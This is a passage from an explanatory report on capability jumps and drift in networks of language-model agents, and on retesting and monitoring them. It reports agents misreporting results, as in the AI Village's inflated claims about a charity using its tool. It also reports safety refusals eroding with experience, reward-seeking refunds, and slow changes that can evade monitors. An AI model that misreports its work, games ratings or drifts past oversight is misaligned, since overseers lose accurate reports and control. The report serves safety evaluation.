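Even then, the change is gradual in any real search. In tests with 80 agents, Zheng and colleagues found that the success rate rose over a relatively narrower range of communication degrees as the answer grew from three parts to eight, but the curve stayed smooth. Passing the critical degree also doesn't guarantee success, because at that point the wrong candidates have only stopped multiplying. If the team started with 100 wrong candidates and finally picked at random among the right answer and the wrong ones that remained,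 its chance of success at the critical degree would be about 1%. In the example with 16 parts, the chance would not reach 50% until each agent had 16 or 17 contacts, or somewhat fewer if the agents' own tests helped. An evaluator who used the critical degree as an alarm would therefore get some warning before the team was likely to succeed.

### How well the theory fits language models

Zheng and colleagues tested the formula on three searches with recombining parts: an artificial puzzle, a fault in the configuration of aircraft collision-avoidance software, and an equation of motion built from a library of 16 possible terms. Each search used a team of 40 agents. When simple rules controlled the agents, the measured critical degrees closely matched the theory, with a concordance of 0.93 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement).

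The fit was mixed for language models. The table gives the range across four models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna). The predictions differ slightly from those of the short formula, which gives 5.5 for the puzzle.

| Search | Predicted critical degree | Software reports every result | Agents choose what to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 6.1 | 6.4 to 6.9 | 7.1 to 16.0 |
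| Aircraft software | 10.9 | 10.1 to 12.9 | 12.9 to 29.2 |
| Equation of motion | 6.1 | 8.2 to 11.0 | 8.5 to 17.1 |

These values are interpolations, since Zheng and colleagues tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 contacts. The puzzle results in the third column all lie between 0 and 8 contacts. They are good evidence that the theory is roughly right for that task, but not that it is accurate to within half a contact.

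One reason for the misfit is that agents withheld results, especially negative ones. When Qwen3.5-9B agents could choose what to report for the good of the team, they passed on about half of their positive findings and 36% of their negative ones. GPT-6 Luna agents passed on 84% of both kinds, and their critical degrees were much closer to the prediction. False reports were rare, about 1% at most, even though the prompt allowed them.

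The language-model agents also tended to pick the same promising tests, rather than choosing at random as the theory assumes, so their reports repeated one another. When Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort, the average number of different parts tested in the aircraft search fell from 25.5 to 11.3, and the critical degree mostly rose. Yet individual agents were at least as likely as before to finish the search. A more capable model can therefore need more communication to reach the transition, so an evaluator can't use the critical degree as a substitute for the success rate.

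### Sudden agreement

Most research on phase transitions in groups of language models concerns agreement, not capability. A group can suddenly agree on a wrong answer, and a group of 45 agents that each find different software flaws can become more capable without agreeing on anything. The two transitions coincide when a group's output is its consensus, as in a debate, because a sudden change in the winning answer also changes what the group gets right. Agreement could itself be dangerous if the agents agreed to collude. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins derives thresholds for collusion in simulated groups.

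The studies differ in what they varied and in where their predictions came from.

| Study | What can change suddenly | Basis of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* | The outcome becomes certain above a critical group size | Responses of single agents, put into simulations |
| El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents* | Scattered opinions line up | A model fitted to records of whole groups |
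| Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* | A norm spreads through the group | Network structure and fixed rules of behaviour |
| Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* | The group switches between a right and a wrong consensus | Responses of single agents |
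| Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* | A post spreads to most of the network | Responses of single agents, measured for each number of contacts |

Flint and colleagues had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and rewarded them for matching. In small groups, either word could win by luck. Above a critical size, the same word won every time. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Their theory predicts from single-agent responses which word should win in an infinitely large group, but they had to find the critical size by simulation.

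El and colleagues adapted a model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and heat disturbs the alignment. Their agents respond to social pressure, and a "social temperature" measures how randomly they respond. They studied over 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, and found that the groups were below the critical temperature, which explains why opinions hardened as the agents talked. The fitted model also worked on networks that weren't used to fit it. But fitting it requires records of groups in action, so it can't be used to predict what will happen until some groups have run.

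Agents can also agree without influencing one another much. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed small models on a grid where each saw its four neighbours' answers. The models' built-in preference for yes or no outweighed their neighbours' influence, and the groups changed gradually rather than undergoing a genuine phase transition.

Fukushima tried to predict a critical point before running any groups. In groups of 32, each agent read some of the other 31 agents' messages and judged whether a claim was true. From 31,824 queries to single agents running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Fukushima calculated that groups should be unable to reach a wrong consensus once agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average. Agents that read fewer messages should be less influenced by a wrong majority, so their own tendency towards the right answer should prevail.

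The prediction failed. The correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time when three quarters of the agents began with the right answer. Fukushima traced most of the error to the claims' wording. The model tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted, and it leaned less towards the right answer on the new claims than on those used for the calculation. Once Fukushima measured this leaning for each new claim, the same theory reproduced the results.

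On a second model, Qwen3 8B, Fukushima measured how single agents responded to each claim and used those responses to calculate what share of a group had to start with the right answer for that answer to win. The calculation predicted the type of outcome correctly in 15 of 16 conditions. In the 11 conditions where the outcome depended on the starting share, the calculated tipping point was off by an average of four percentage points. Fukushima refined the calculation after the experiment, but it used no group results as input.

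Baumann and Starnini also used tests of single agents to forecast how political posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. They asked single agents whether they would share a post after a given number of the accounts they followed had done so. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared the post at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared, which is the same in both cases, were wrong, but those that also included the number of contacts closely matched how far the posts spread and how many initial sharers it took to tip the network.

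Of the five studies, only these two calculated a critical point from single-agent measurements alone and then confirmed it in groups of language models, and Fukushima did so with only one of two models. Baumann and Starnini's test conditions were also favourable, because their agents had no memory and saw exactly the information that the researchers had measured. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, warns that forecasting one agent's next opinion better may not improve forecasts of the group, because small errors feed into every later round. Evaluators should therefore check such predictions on at least a few real groups.

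Network structure also affects how a norm spreads. Lu and colleagues simulated agents that followed fixed rules, starting with a few supporters of a norm. When agents interacted in threes, raising the initial share of supporters from 5% to 15% raised final adoption from 1.6% to 96.6%. When they interacted in pairs, an initial share of 5% led to about 91% adoption. Lu and colleagues judged that Moltbook, a social network with 1.6 million registered AI agents, was below the threshold for this kind of sudden change because a few popular accounts dominated its discussions. Structure alone didn't decide the outcome with real models, since adoption under identical conditions ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost complete with GPT-5.4.

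### A jump without growth

Capability could also jump while the number of agents and connections stays the same. In the aircraft search, the critical degree for 40 Qwen3.5-9B agents was 29.2 when they chose what to report and 12.9 when software reported every result. A team whose agents each had 20 contacts would therefore go from below the critical degree to above it by switching to automatic reporting. A new communication standard that made agents attach all their test results to their messages could move many networks above their critical degrees at once.

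A better orchestrator could have a similar effect by rearranging existing agents. Qian and colleagues compared a chain of agents with a star, in which one agent passes work to all the others. Both arrangements use the same number of agents for a given number of positions. With about four positions, the chain scored 66% on a test of general knowledge and 37% on programming, while the star scored 45% and 55%. Either arrangement alone averages at most 52% across the two tests. An orchestrator that chose the better one for each kind of task would average 61% without new agents or a better model.

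A curve of capability against network size holds only for one orchestrator and one set of communication rules, so evaluators have to measure it again if either changes. Companies usually publish a new communication standard before most networks adopt it, so evaluators could first try it on a test network of the same size as the real one. They should include tasks that the network almost always fails, because those have the most room for a jump.

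## How capability changes as agents gain memories, skills and tools

A network can also become more capable while its models, size and communication rules stay the same. Agents save notes, write reusable programs and connect to new services, and each addition can change what the network is able to do the next day. Capability drift is a gain or loss in what a system can do that occurs after testing, without any change to its underlying models.

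### How agents build on earlier work

An agent solves a problem and saves the method. When a similar problem comes up, it retrieves the method and builds on it to solve something harder. Voyager, a well-known early example from 2023, played Minecraft by writing short programs, checking whether they worked and saving the successful ones in a skill library.

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended this loop to groups of three agents, each in its own Minecraft world. Every morning, an agent sets a goal and retrieves what seems relevant. At the end of the day, the game pauses while the agent reviews what happened. It keeps notes about its own locations and possessions private, and puts general lessons and programs in a shared store. Other agents can run a shared program immediately, but only its author can change it. Every two days, a language model merges the written lessons, combining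 duplicates and resolving contradictions.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this system reduced deaths per agent over 30 game days from 27.9 without stored knowledge to 16.2. Six of 30 agents obtained obsidian, which takes many steps to get, and none did so without stored knowledge. The system processed about 4.2 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long. But with two of the four models tested, fewer agents made diamond tools when they had stored knowledge, and for one of these models the number fell from 29 of 30 to 13.

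### What changes when agents share a store

By day 30, each agent could use about 132 skills, including about 44 it had written itself. With every model, 62% to 65% of the skills that agents used came from another agent. But heavy use of shared skills doesn't prove that sharing helped much. When Yuan and colleagues turned sharing off, the number of agents with obsidian fell from six to two and the number with diamond tools fell from 24 to 21, differences small enough to be due to chance. Deaths rose only from 16.2 to 17.4, so most of the reduction in deaths came from agents' own experience.

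Sharing can even hurt performance if nobody merges the lessons. When agents received every lesson word for word instead of a merged version, only 14 of 30 made diamond tools. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) also reports better results when agents consolidate their own experience before sharing it. *MemCo* (2026) reports that a shared lesson's value depends on the receiving agent's environment.

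The clearest effect of sharing is that agents improve faster. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a shared memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions. The total experience was the same, but the group could collect it in parallel. An evaluator who has measured how quickly one agent improves could therefore greatly underestimate how quickly a group with a shared memory will improve.

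A store can also move to a different network. Yuan and colleagues gave one to new agents that used a weaker model, and seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without one. A network that imports a store could immediately gain months of experience.

### Memory

Saving notes takes few extra tokens, but it doesn't reliably make agents better. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents five trading tasks to learn from, using a mix of real and simulated market data. Before the first task and after each one, they tested every agent on new tasks with a read-only copy of its memory. Three methods that saved summaries or rules used only 5% to 8% more tokens than an agent that saved nothing, but scored slightly worse on average.

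Five tasks may be too few for notes to become useful. In the Minecraft experiment, agents without their private memory never obtained obsidian, but they died less often (11.6 times instead of 16.2), possibly because they attempted less dangerous work. One addition can improve some abilities and harm others, so an evaluator has to measure drift separately for each important task.

### Skill libraries

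Agents no longer have to write all their own skills. Public registries offer skills as folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, which an agent can open as needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about two million in a later survey, though the later figure includes duplicates across sources.

Li and colleagues also tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, a small sample, success rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Success on one intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%. A typical task would probably benefit less, because they excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.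 Skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill prescribed a needlessly complicated method.

Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. The agents wrote these skills before attempting the task and had no results to learn from, so this doesn't contradict the Minecraft results. In the trading experiment, agents wrote skills after receiving feedback. The best method, SkillBoost, clearly improved their scores but used 3.6 times as many tokens as an agent that learned nothing.

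Some improvements did not carry over to new conditions. Another method, SkillOpt, raised scores by 0.76 on tasks like those the agents had practised, but lowered them by 0.27 when the market information or the competing traders changed. SkillBoost raised scores in both cases, by 1.60 and 0.54 respectively. An evaluator who retested agents only on familiar tasks would overestimate how much more general they had become.

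### New tools and connectors

Agents can also improve their own tools. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them modify their own code and builds further changes on some of the results. Each agent learns only from its own ancestors. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system with one in which pairs of agents could see each other's changes, logs and failures.

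Both systems produced the same number of agents and used the same models in the same order, and a full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000 for either. The best agent from the sharing system solved 71.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the best isolated agent. On Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues identified nine important improvements to the agents' tools. The best sharing agent had eight of them. The best isolated agent had five, although other isolated agents had discovered the four it lacked.

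The sharing system rose from 20% to 71%, but Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger model partway through, so the rise doesn't measure drift. The 14-point difference between the two systems is better evidence of what shared experience can add.

A connector, which gives an agent access to an outside service, can immediately expand what the agent can do. An agent that can't make payments can't hire anyone, however good its notes are, but it may be able to as soon as its owner connects a payment account. A list of an agent's tools made before a test may also be incomplete, because the agent may build more during the test. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, builds new tools for itself while it works, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

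New tools can also introduce security risks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had agents create a tool for one task and reuse it in a second, more security-sensitive one. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was faulty or because they used it carelessly. When agents were asked to import public code with hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised the refusal rate to 69%.

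### Lost skills, stale notes and copied errors

A skill library with limited space can lose useful skills as agents learn new ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with the least-used skills deleted whenever the library was full. With GPT-4o mini, the final algebra score was 82.6%, compared with 84.4% when the system instead merged similar skills and protected those that had often been useful.

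The difference was larger when agents rewrote their whole working procedure. After adapting to difficult customer-service tasks, agents solved 41.8% of simple ones, compared with 52.8% when the system discouraged changes to methods that already worked. Agents without this safeguard had added so many checks that they sometimes rejected valid actions.

Notes can also become less accurate as agents summarise them. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share goals and a group chat. The agents regularly condense their memories, and tend to keep their conclusions but drop their doubts. In one case, they had built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence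 that the tool was useful. They later told other people that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Kozobarich also found that the agents wrote handover notes and guides that other agents rarely opened. The size of a store is therefore a poor measure of how much agents have learned. A better measure is how often they retrieve an entry and whether they then succeed.

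### Safety behaviour that weakens with experience

Agents may become more willing to do harmful tasks even if all their experience comes from harmless ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) gave seven models memories of ordinary web and household tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was only 38%, so the longer prompt does not explain the rise. They attribute it to the memories containing mostly examples of completing tasks and few of refusing.

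Most of the increase came early and did not reverse. Saving examples of refusals limited the increase but also made agents refuse more harmless requests. Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of learning from software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

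For a dangerous-capability test, it matters whether the agent has learned something new or has only stopped refusing. If the original evaluator had already found a way around the model's refusals, as good elicitation requires, the score might not change when the agent stops refusing. If the evaluator hadn't, the network could cross a danger threshold without acquiring any new skill.

### How long a test result stays valid

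A test describes a network with the store it had on that day. Suppose each of n agents adds a entries per day to a shared store, and each entry raises the network's score by at most g percentage points. If the score was M points below the threshold when the evaluator tested it, the network can't cross the threshold for at least

t = M / (g × n × a) days.

With ten times as many agents, the result stays valid for a tenth as long. The Minecraft agents each wrote about 1.5 skills per game day, so a group of three added about 4.4 per game day to its library. At the same rate, 950 agents, the number in Anthropic's enzyme search, would add about 1,400 a day.

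Real improvement would usually be slower, because agents duplicate one another's discoveries and many entries are useless. But a single entry can matter far more than the average one. Shao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent every ten rounds and found that it behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. Since the previous test, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

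### Ways to keep a test result current

Evaluators have four main options, which they can combine.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on a schedule | Simple to plan and enforce | Allows more drift when the store grows faster |
| Retest after a set number of additions | Keeps pace with growth | Treats trivial and important additions alike |
| Test with the live store attached | Includes what the agents have already learned | The result still goes out of date |
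| Leave a safety margin | Gives some protection between tests | Hard to choose the right size |

Testing the customer-service agent on a fixed schedule of every 50 rounds would have missed the change until round 100. Testing after a set number of additions adapts better to a growing network, but the evaluator should also retest when an agent gains a new permission or the rules for saving experience change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete record of updates can fail to show drift if the criterion for selecting them has changed.

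Any retest should include the live store. Lin and colleagues' method is a good model because agents can read a copy of the store but can't save the test questions in it. Lin and colleagues also repeated the test with the store switched off, which shows how much of the score depends on it. The tasks also have to stay the same between tests. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that SkillsBench has changed between versions, so a difference between two published scores may come from the tasks instead of the agents.

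*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would match the effect of improvements such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. Most of the improvements reviewed had the same effect as more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some as more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for these improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers could use these estimates to set a safety margin, adding safeguards early if a model trained with five or twenty times the computation would be likely to cross the threshold.

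The later SkillsBench results can be used to set a margin in percentage points. The average gain was 16.6 points, and the largest gain for any combination of model and scaffold was 25.7. But the ten tasks that benefited most gained an average of 67 points, so a margin based on average gains could be far too small for a particular dangerous task.

### A worked retest rule

Suppose a network becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a certain kind of cyberattack 50% of the time. The evaluator starts a retest whenever the agents have added 100 entries to their store since the last test began. The agents add 20 entries a day. Earlier tests suggest that 100 entries raise the success rate by at most 5 points, or 0.05 points each. Each test takes two days and consists of 96 runs, which give a margin of error of about 10 points.

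By the time a new result arrives, the previous one may be 140 entries out of date: 100 before the retest began and 40 while it was running. The evaluator should therefore add safeguards if the measured success rate reaches

50 − (0.05 × 140) − 10 = 33%.

The rule can still miss a dangerous network. A network with a true success rate of 43% could reach 50% before the next result, and it has about a 2% chance of scoring below 33% by luck. False alarms are much more common. A network whose true rate stayed at 35% would trigger the safeguards in about two tests out of three. More runs would reduce both errors.

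A 30-day schedule would be much less practical, because a result could be 640 entries out of date and the evaluator would have to act at a score of 8%. With ten times as many agents, even the rule based on additions would work less well, because the network would add 400 entries during each two-day test. The evaluator would then have to act at 15% and run several tests at once to keep up.

The most serious error comes from assuming that no entry adds more than 0.05 points. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 points on average for tasks that came with a single expert-written skill. One imported skill could therefore take a network from 32% to 50%, and the evaluator might not find out for a week. Live alarms, which the next section covers, might shorten that delay. A safer rule is to test imported skills and new connectors before any agent can use them.

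The same approach can work for the fast-growing store. If the owner holds back new entries while each test is running, results are never more than 100 entries out of date, and the evaluator can act at 35% however many agents there are. But the agents would learn more slowly. With ten times as many agents, the owner would have to hold back entries for two days after every half-day of work.

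## Monitoring a live network for a change in capability

Between retests, evaluators' main evidence is the records that agents leave as they work. A live monitor would analyse those records continuously and identify the groups of agents that most need retesting.

### Signals of a new capability

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that any group of agents completes and the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", which are stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. A sudden improvement in problem-solving would worry them more if the agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

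The hardest task the network has completed is the most direct of these signals because it reflects capability itself. A stable group is much weaker evidence. Agents that process a company's payroll might work together for years without gaining a new ability, while a dangerous group might form for a single afternoon. The links between agents are still worth watching because, as *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* also argues, better routing or communication protocols could push a population into a coordinated state even if no individual agent changes.

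All of these signals are proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* lists emergent capabilities and tools for overseeing agent networks among the research the foundation wants to fund. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) presents an automatic monitor for whole groups of agents and tests it in simulations, but the monitor tracks how agents behave, not what they can do.

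### From logs to clusters

A monitor needs at least four kinds of record.

| Record | What it is for | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's identity, owner and model | Following an agent over time | A restarted agent looks like a new one |
| Messages, payments and changes to shared files | Finding links between agents | Agents that coordinate through a file look unconnected |
| Tool calls and permissions | Seeing what each agent contributes | A new tool looks like better teamwork |
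| Tasks and their outcomes | Scoring capability | The monitor can measure only activity |

Outcomes are the hardest to record because agents' own reports can be unreliable, as they were in the AI Village. A customer, an evaluator or a checking program has to confirm that the task succeeded.

The evaluator then builds a graph in which each agent is a node and each working relationship is a link. The evaluator can measure a link's strength by counting only the messages and files that the recipient used, so that routine updates don't get too much weight. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes graphs that also have nodes for tools, skills and models, and labelled links for permissions and reliability. Developers can use such a graph to find a replacement when an agent loses access to a resource. An evaluator could use the same graph for monitoring, although most existing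 systems store capability only as scores or routing rules.

The next step is to find clusters, which are groups of agents with more links among themselves than chance would produce. A common measure is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. In its simplest form, it is

Q = Σ [L꜀/m − (d꜀/2m)²],

where the sum runs over the clusters, m is the total number of links, L꜀ is the number of links inside cluster c, and d꜀ is the total number of links that c's members have, counted member by member. Suppose two teams of three agents have links between all their own members and one link to the other team. There are seven links in total. Each team has three internal links and a d꜀ of 7, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating all six agents as one cluster gives a Q of zero. Software searches for the division with the highest Q it can find.

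The evaluator checks whether a cluster is stable by comparing its membership from one week to the next. If a cluster of ten agents loses two members and gains two, eight of the twelve agents involved appear in both weeks, an overlap of 67%.

### Copied and short-lived agents

Researchers developed many of these methods for human social networks, where a person remains the same person and has time for only so many conversations. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can disappear and restart, copy themselves, and create proxies and subagents.

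If an owner restarts ten agents every morning under new names, each day's cluster shares no members with the previous day's, so a team that has worked together for months looks new every day. An orchestrator that starts 500 copies for an hour causes the opposite error, because it creates a huge cluster even if all the copies are doing the same simple job. If two agents communicate through a different proxy each time, one strong link between them appears as many weak ones.

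The evaluator can reduce these errors by tracking what persists, such as the owner and the memory store. If all agents with the same owner and store count as one node, the restarted team keeps its identity and the 500 copies no longer form a cluster. Merging all agents that run the same model would wrongly connect unrelated companies. Even merging by owner and store would hide the change if the 500 copies began to specialise and divide up the work, so the evaluator also needs to keep the detailed graph.

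### Giving each cluster a capability score

The evaluator could estimate a time horizon for each cluster, as METR does for single agents, but customers choose the tasks. If a company gives its agents harder work as they improve, their success rate may stay flat while their capability rises. Switching to only easy work raises their success rate without any new capability.

A fixed set of probe tasks avoids this problem. The evaluator mixes them into the cluster's ordinary work and changes the questions regularly but keeps their difficulty the same. For dangerous tasks, testing an isolated copy of the cluster with a copy of its store is safer. With 25 probe tasks a week and a success rate near 50%, the weekly score will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from chance alone.

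Ordinary logs are even less useful for detecting new abilities that arise from new collaborations. If two agents together complete a task that neither has completed before, it may be because nobody had asked either of them to try. Monitoring can at best help identify which groups to test for collective gain.

### Detecting a small but lasting rise

An evaluator who reacted to every good week would have constant false alarms. The CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", instead adds up evidence over time. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control. To look for a rise, the evaluator calculates

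Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. Here xₜ is how far the latest score lies above its usual average, in standard deviations. The allowance k prevents small fluctuations from adding up. According to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, people generally set it to half the size of the rise they want to detect. The sum returns to zero when the evidence disappears, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, so only a sustained change triggers the alarm.

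Suppose k is 0.5, h is 5, and the readings for eight weeks are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.3, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The sum after each week is 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 2.2, 3.5, 4.2 and 5.2, and the last value triggers the alarm. Every reading is less than two standard deviations above average, so no single week would have attracted much attention.

With these settings, CUSUM averages 465 periods between false alarms and takes 10.4 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to the software company JMP. A simpler chart that reacts only to readings more than three standard deviations from average has a false alarm every 370 periods and takes 44 to detect the same shift. CUSUM is therefore better for small changes. For a cluster with 25 weekly probe tasks, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% is a shift of one standard deviation and would take about ten weeks to detect. With 100 tasks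 a week, the same rise would be two standard deviations and take about four weeks.

If an evaluator watched 1,000 clusters every week, 465 weeks between false alarms would mean about two a week. But SigmaXL, another software company, notes that this figure is for a two-sided chart, which looks for both rises and falls. The formula above looks only for rises. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives the rule for combining the two sides:

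1/ARL = 1/ARL⁺ + 1/ARL⁻,

where ARL is the average number of periods before an alarm, ARL⁺ is the average for rises alone and ARL⁻ is the average for falls alone. By symmetry, a chart that looks only for rises has a false alarm about every 931 weeks, so 1,000 clusters produce about one a week.

Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table uses an approximation by David Siegmund, with k still at 0.5.

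| Alarm level h | False alarms among 1,000 clusters | Delay for a rise of one standard deviation | Delay for a rise of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About one a week | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 7 | About one every seven weeks | 14 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 9 | About one a year | 18 weeks | 7 weeks |

Each extra unit of h adds about two weeks to the delay for the smaller rise but cuts false alarms by almost two thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose five of the 1,000 clusters become more capable each year. With h at 5, there are about 56 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. With h at 9, about five in six are real. An evaluator could use the lower value of h to decide which clusters to retest and the higher value to impose restrictions automatically.

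Taking readings more often doesn't make a small rise much faster to detect unless the evaluator also runs more tasks. If the evaluator spread the same weekly tasks over seven days, and adjusted k and h to keep the false-alarm rate the same, detecting the smaller rise would still take about ten weeks.

These calculations also assume that the evaluator knows each cluster's true average and standard deviation, which SigmaXL warns is unlikely in practice. An average based on 16 weekly readings is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the cluster will have a false alarm about every 139 weeks instead of every 931. An update to a popular model could also trigger hundreds of alarms across many clusters in the same week, and the evaluator would need to look for a common cause before retesting each cluster.

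### Changes in behaviour

Some monitors check for any change in how agents respond, whether or not their success rate has changed. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) describes a method that asks every agent the same questions on two dates. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then places the agents on a map where those with similar answers are close together. To test whether an agent has moved, the method repeatedly shuffles its answers between the two dates. If the shuffled answers rarely produce such a large movement, the change is unlikely to be chance.

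One test of this method used 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. Each agent used the same small model but could search a different politician's tweets up to the date of the test. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics: public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. The public-health answers tended to change most near the middle of the first two years of COVID-19 (a rank correlation of 0.51, p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for general politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and absent for candy (0.01, p = 0.96).

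The candy questions make the result more convincing, because a general change in how politicians tweet would probably have affected those answers too. But the experiment only shows that the method can detect a change in opinions. It doesn't test for a change in ability, since the same model answered throughout and had no new tasks to solve. Bridgeford and Helm also acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide which questions are enough, so a monitor could miss a new skill that its questions don't cover.

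The method also takes a lot of computation to run on individual agents. Each agent answered every question 25 times, which meant 247,500 answers per topic and date and took about three hours on one high-end AI chip. Bridgeford and Helm therefore developed a faster test for whole groups and applied it to Democrats and Republicans. A live monitor would first have to find its groups, and their members might change between the two dates. The group test also had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so testing 1,000 groups every week would produce about 50 false alarms each time. The test seems better suited to checking a few suspicious groups than to monitoring all of them.

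### Learning and the baseline

A network that learns will gradually drift from its original behaviour, so a monitor needs a rule for updating what it treats as normal. Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline with a moving one in a simulation of five GPT-4o mini agents that asked one another questions and saved the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as answers about the weather do. At each step, they reduced the group's behaviour to a single number.

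With limits based on steps 100 to 300, later readings repeatedly fell outside the normal range, although the agents were only keeping up with new facts. With limits based on the most recent 200 steps, most readings stayed inside. But any lasting change becomes part of this moving baseline after 200 steps, so changes that are slow enough, including deliberate ones, may never trigger an alarm. CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline moves, and if its baseline is fixed, ordinary learning eventually triggers an alarm.

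Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. The choice is easier than they suggest when measuring capability, because a network that becomes dangerous through legitimate learning is still dangerous, and the evaluator wants to know about it. Suppose a cluster's success rate on a cyberattack rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 50%. The latest score would always be only two points above the average of the previous three months, but it would eventually be 30 points above a fixed baseline. Capability scores therefore need a fixed baseline or threshold, while a moving baseline is useful for noticing sudden changes in behaviour.

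The simulations were also easier to monitor than a live network would be. Helm and colleagues calculated each reading using data from later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have. They could question every agent, whereas an outside observer may only be able to watch.

### How long a crossing could go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the delay between the moment a system crosses a danger threshold and the moment tests reveal it. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r, which can differ between levels of danger. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If r is constant, the chance that tests have still missed the crossing when the system is d levels past the threshold is

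e^(−rd).

With r at 0.5, for example, there is an 8% chance that a system five levels past the threshold still hasn't set off an alarm.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and a system's danger rises by one level per time step. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the average delay in detecting the crossing from 1.5 steps to 0.5. The researchers then suppose that evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6. The more sensitive tests now miss the crossing about 10% of the time and the less sensitive ones about 40%. Yet the average delay for the less sensitive tests falls to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only detected crossings and many of the late detections have become misses. Evaluators should therefore report the chance of a miss together with the average delay.

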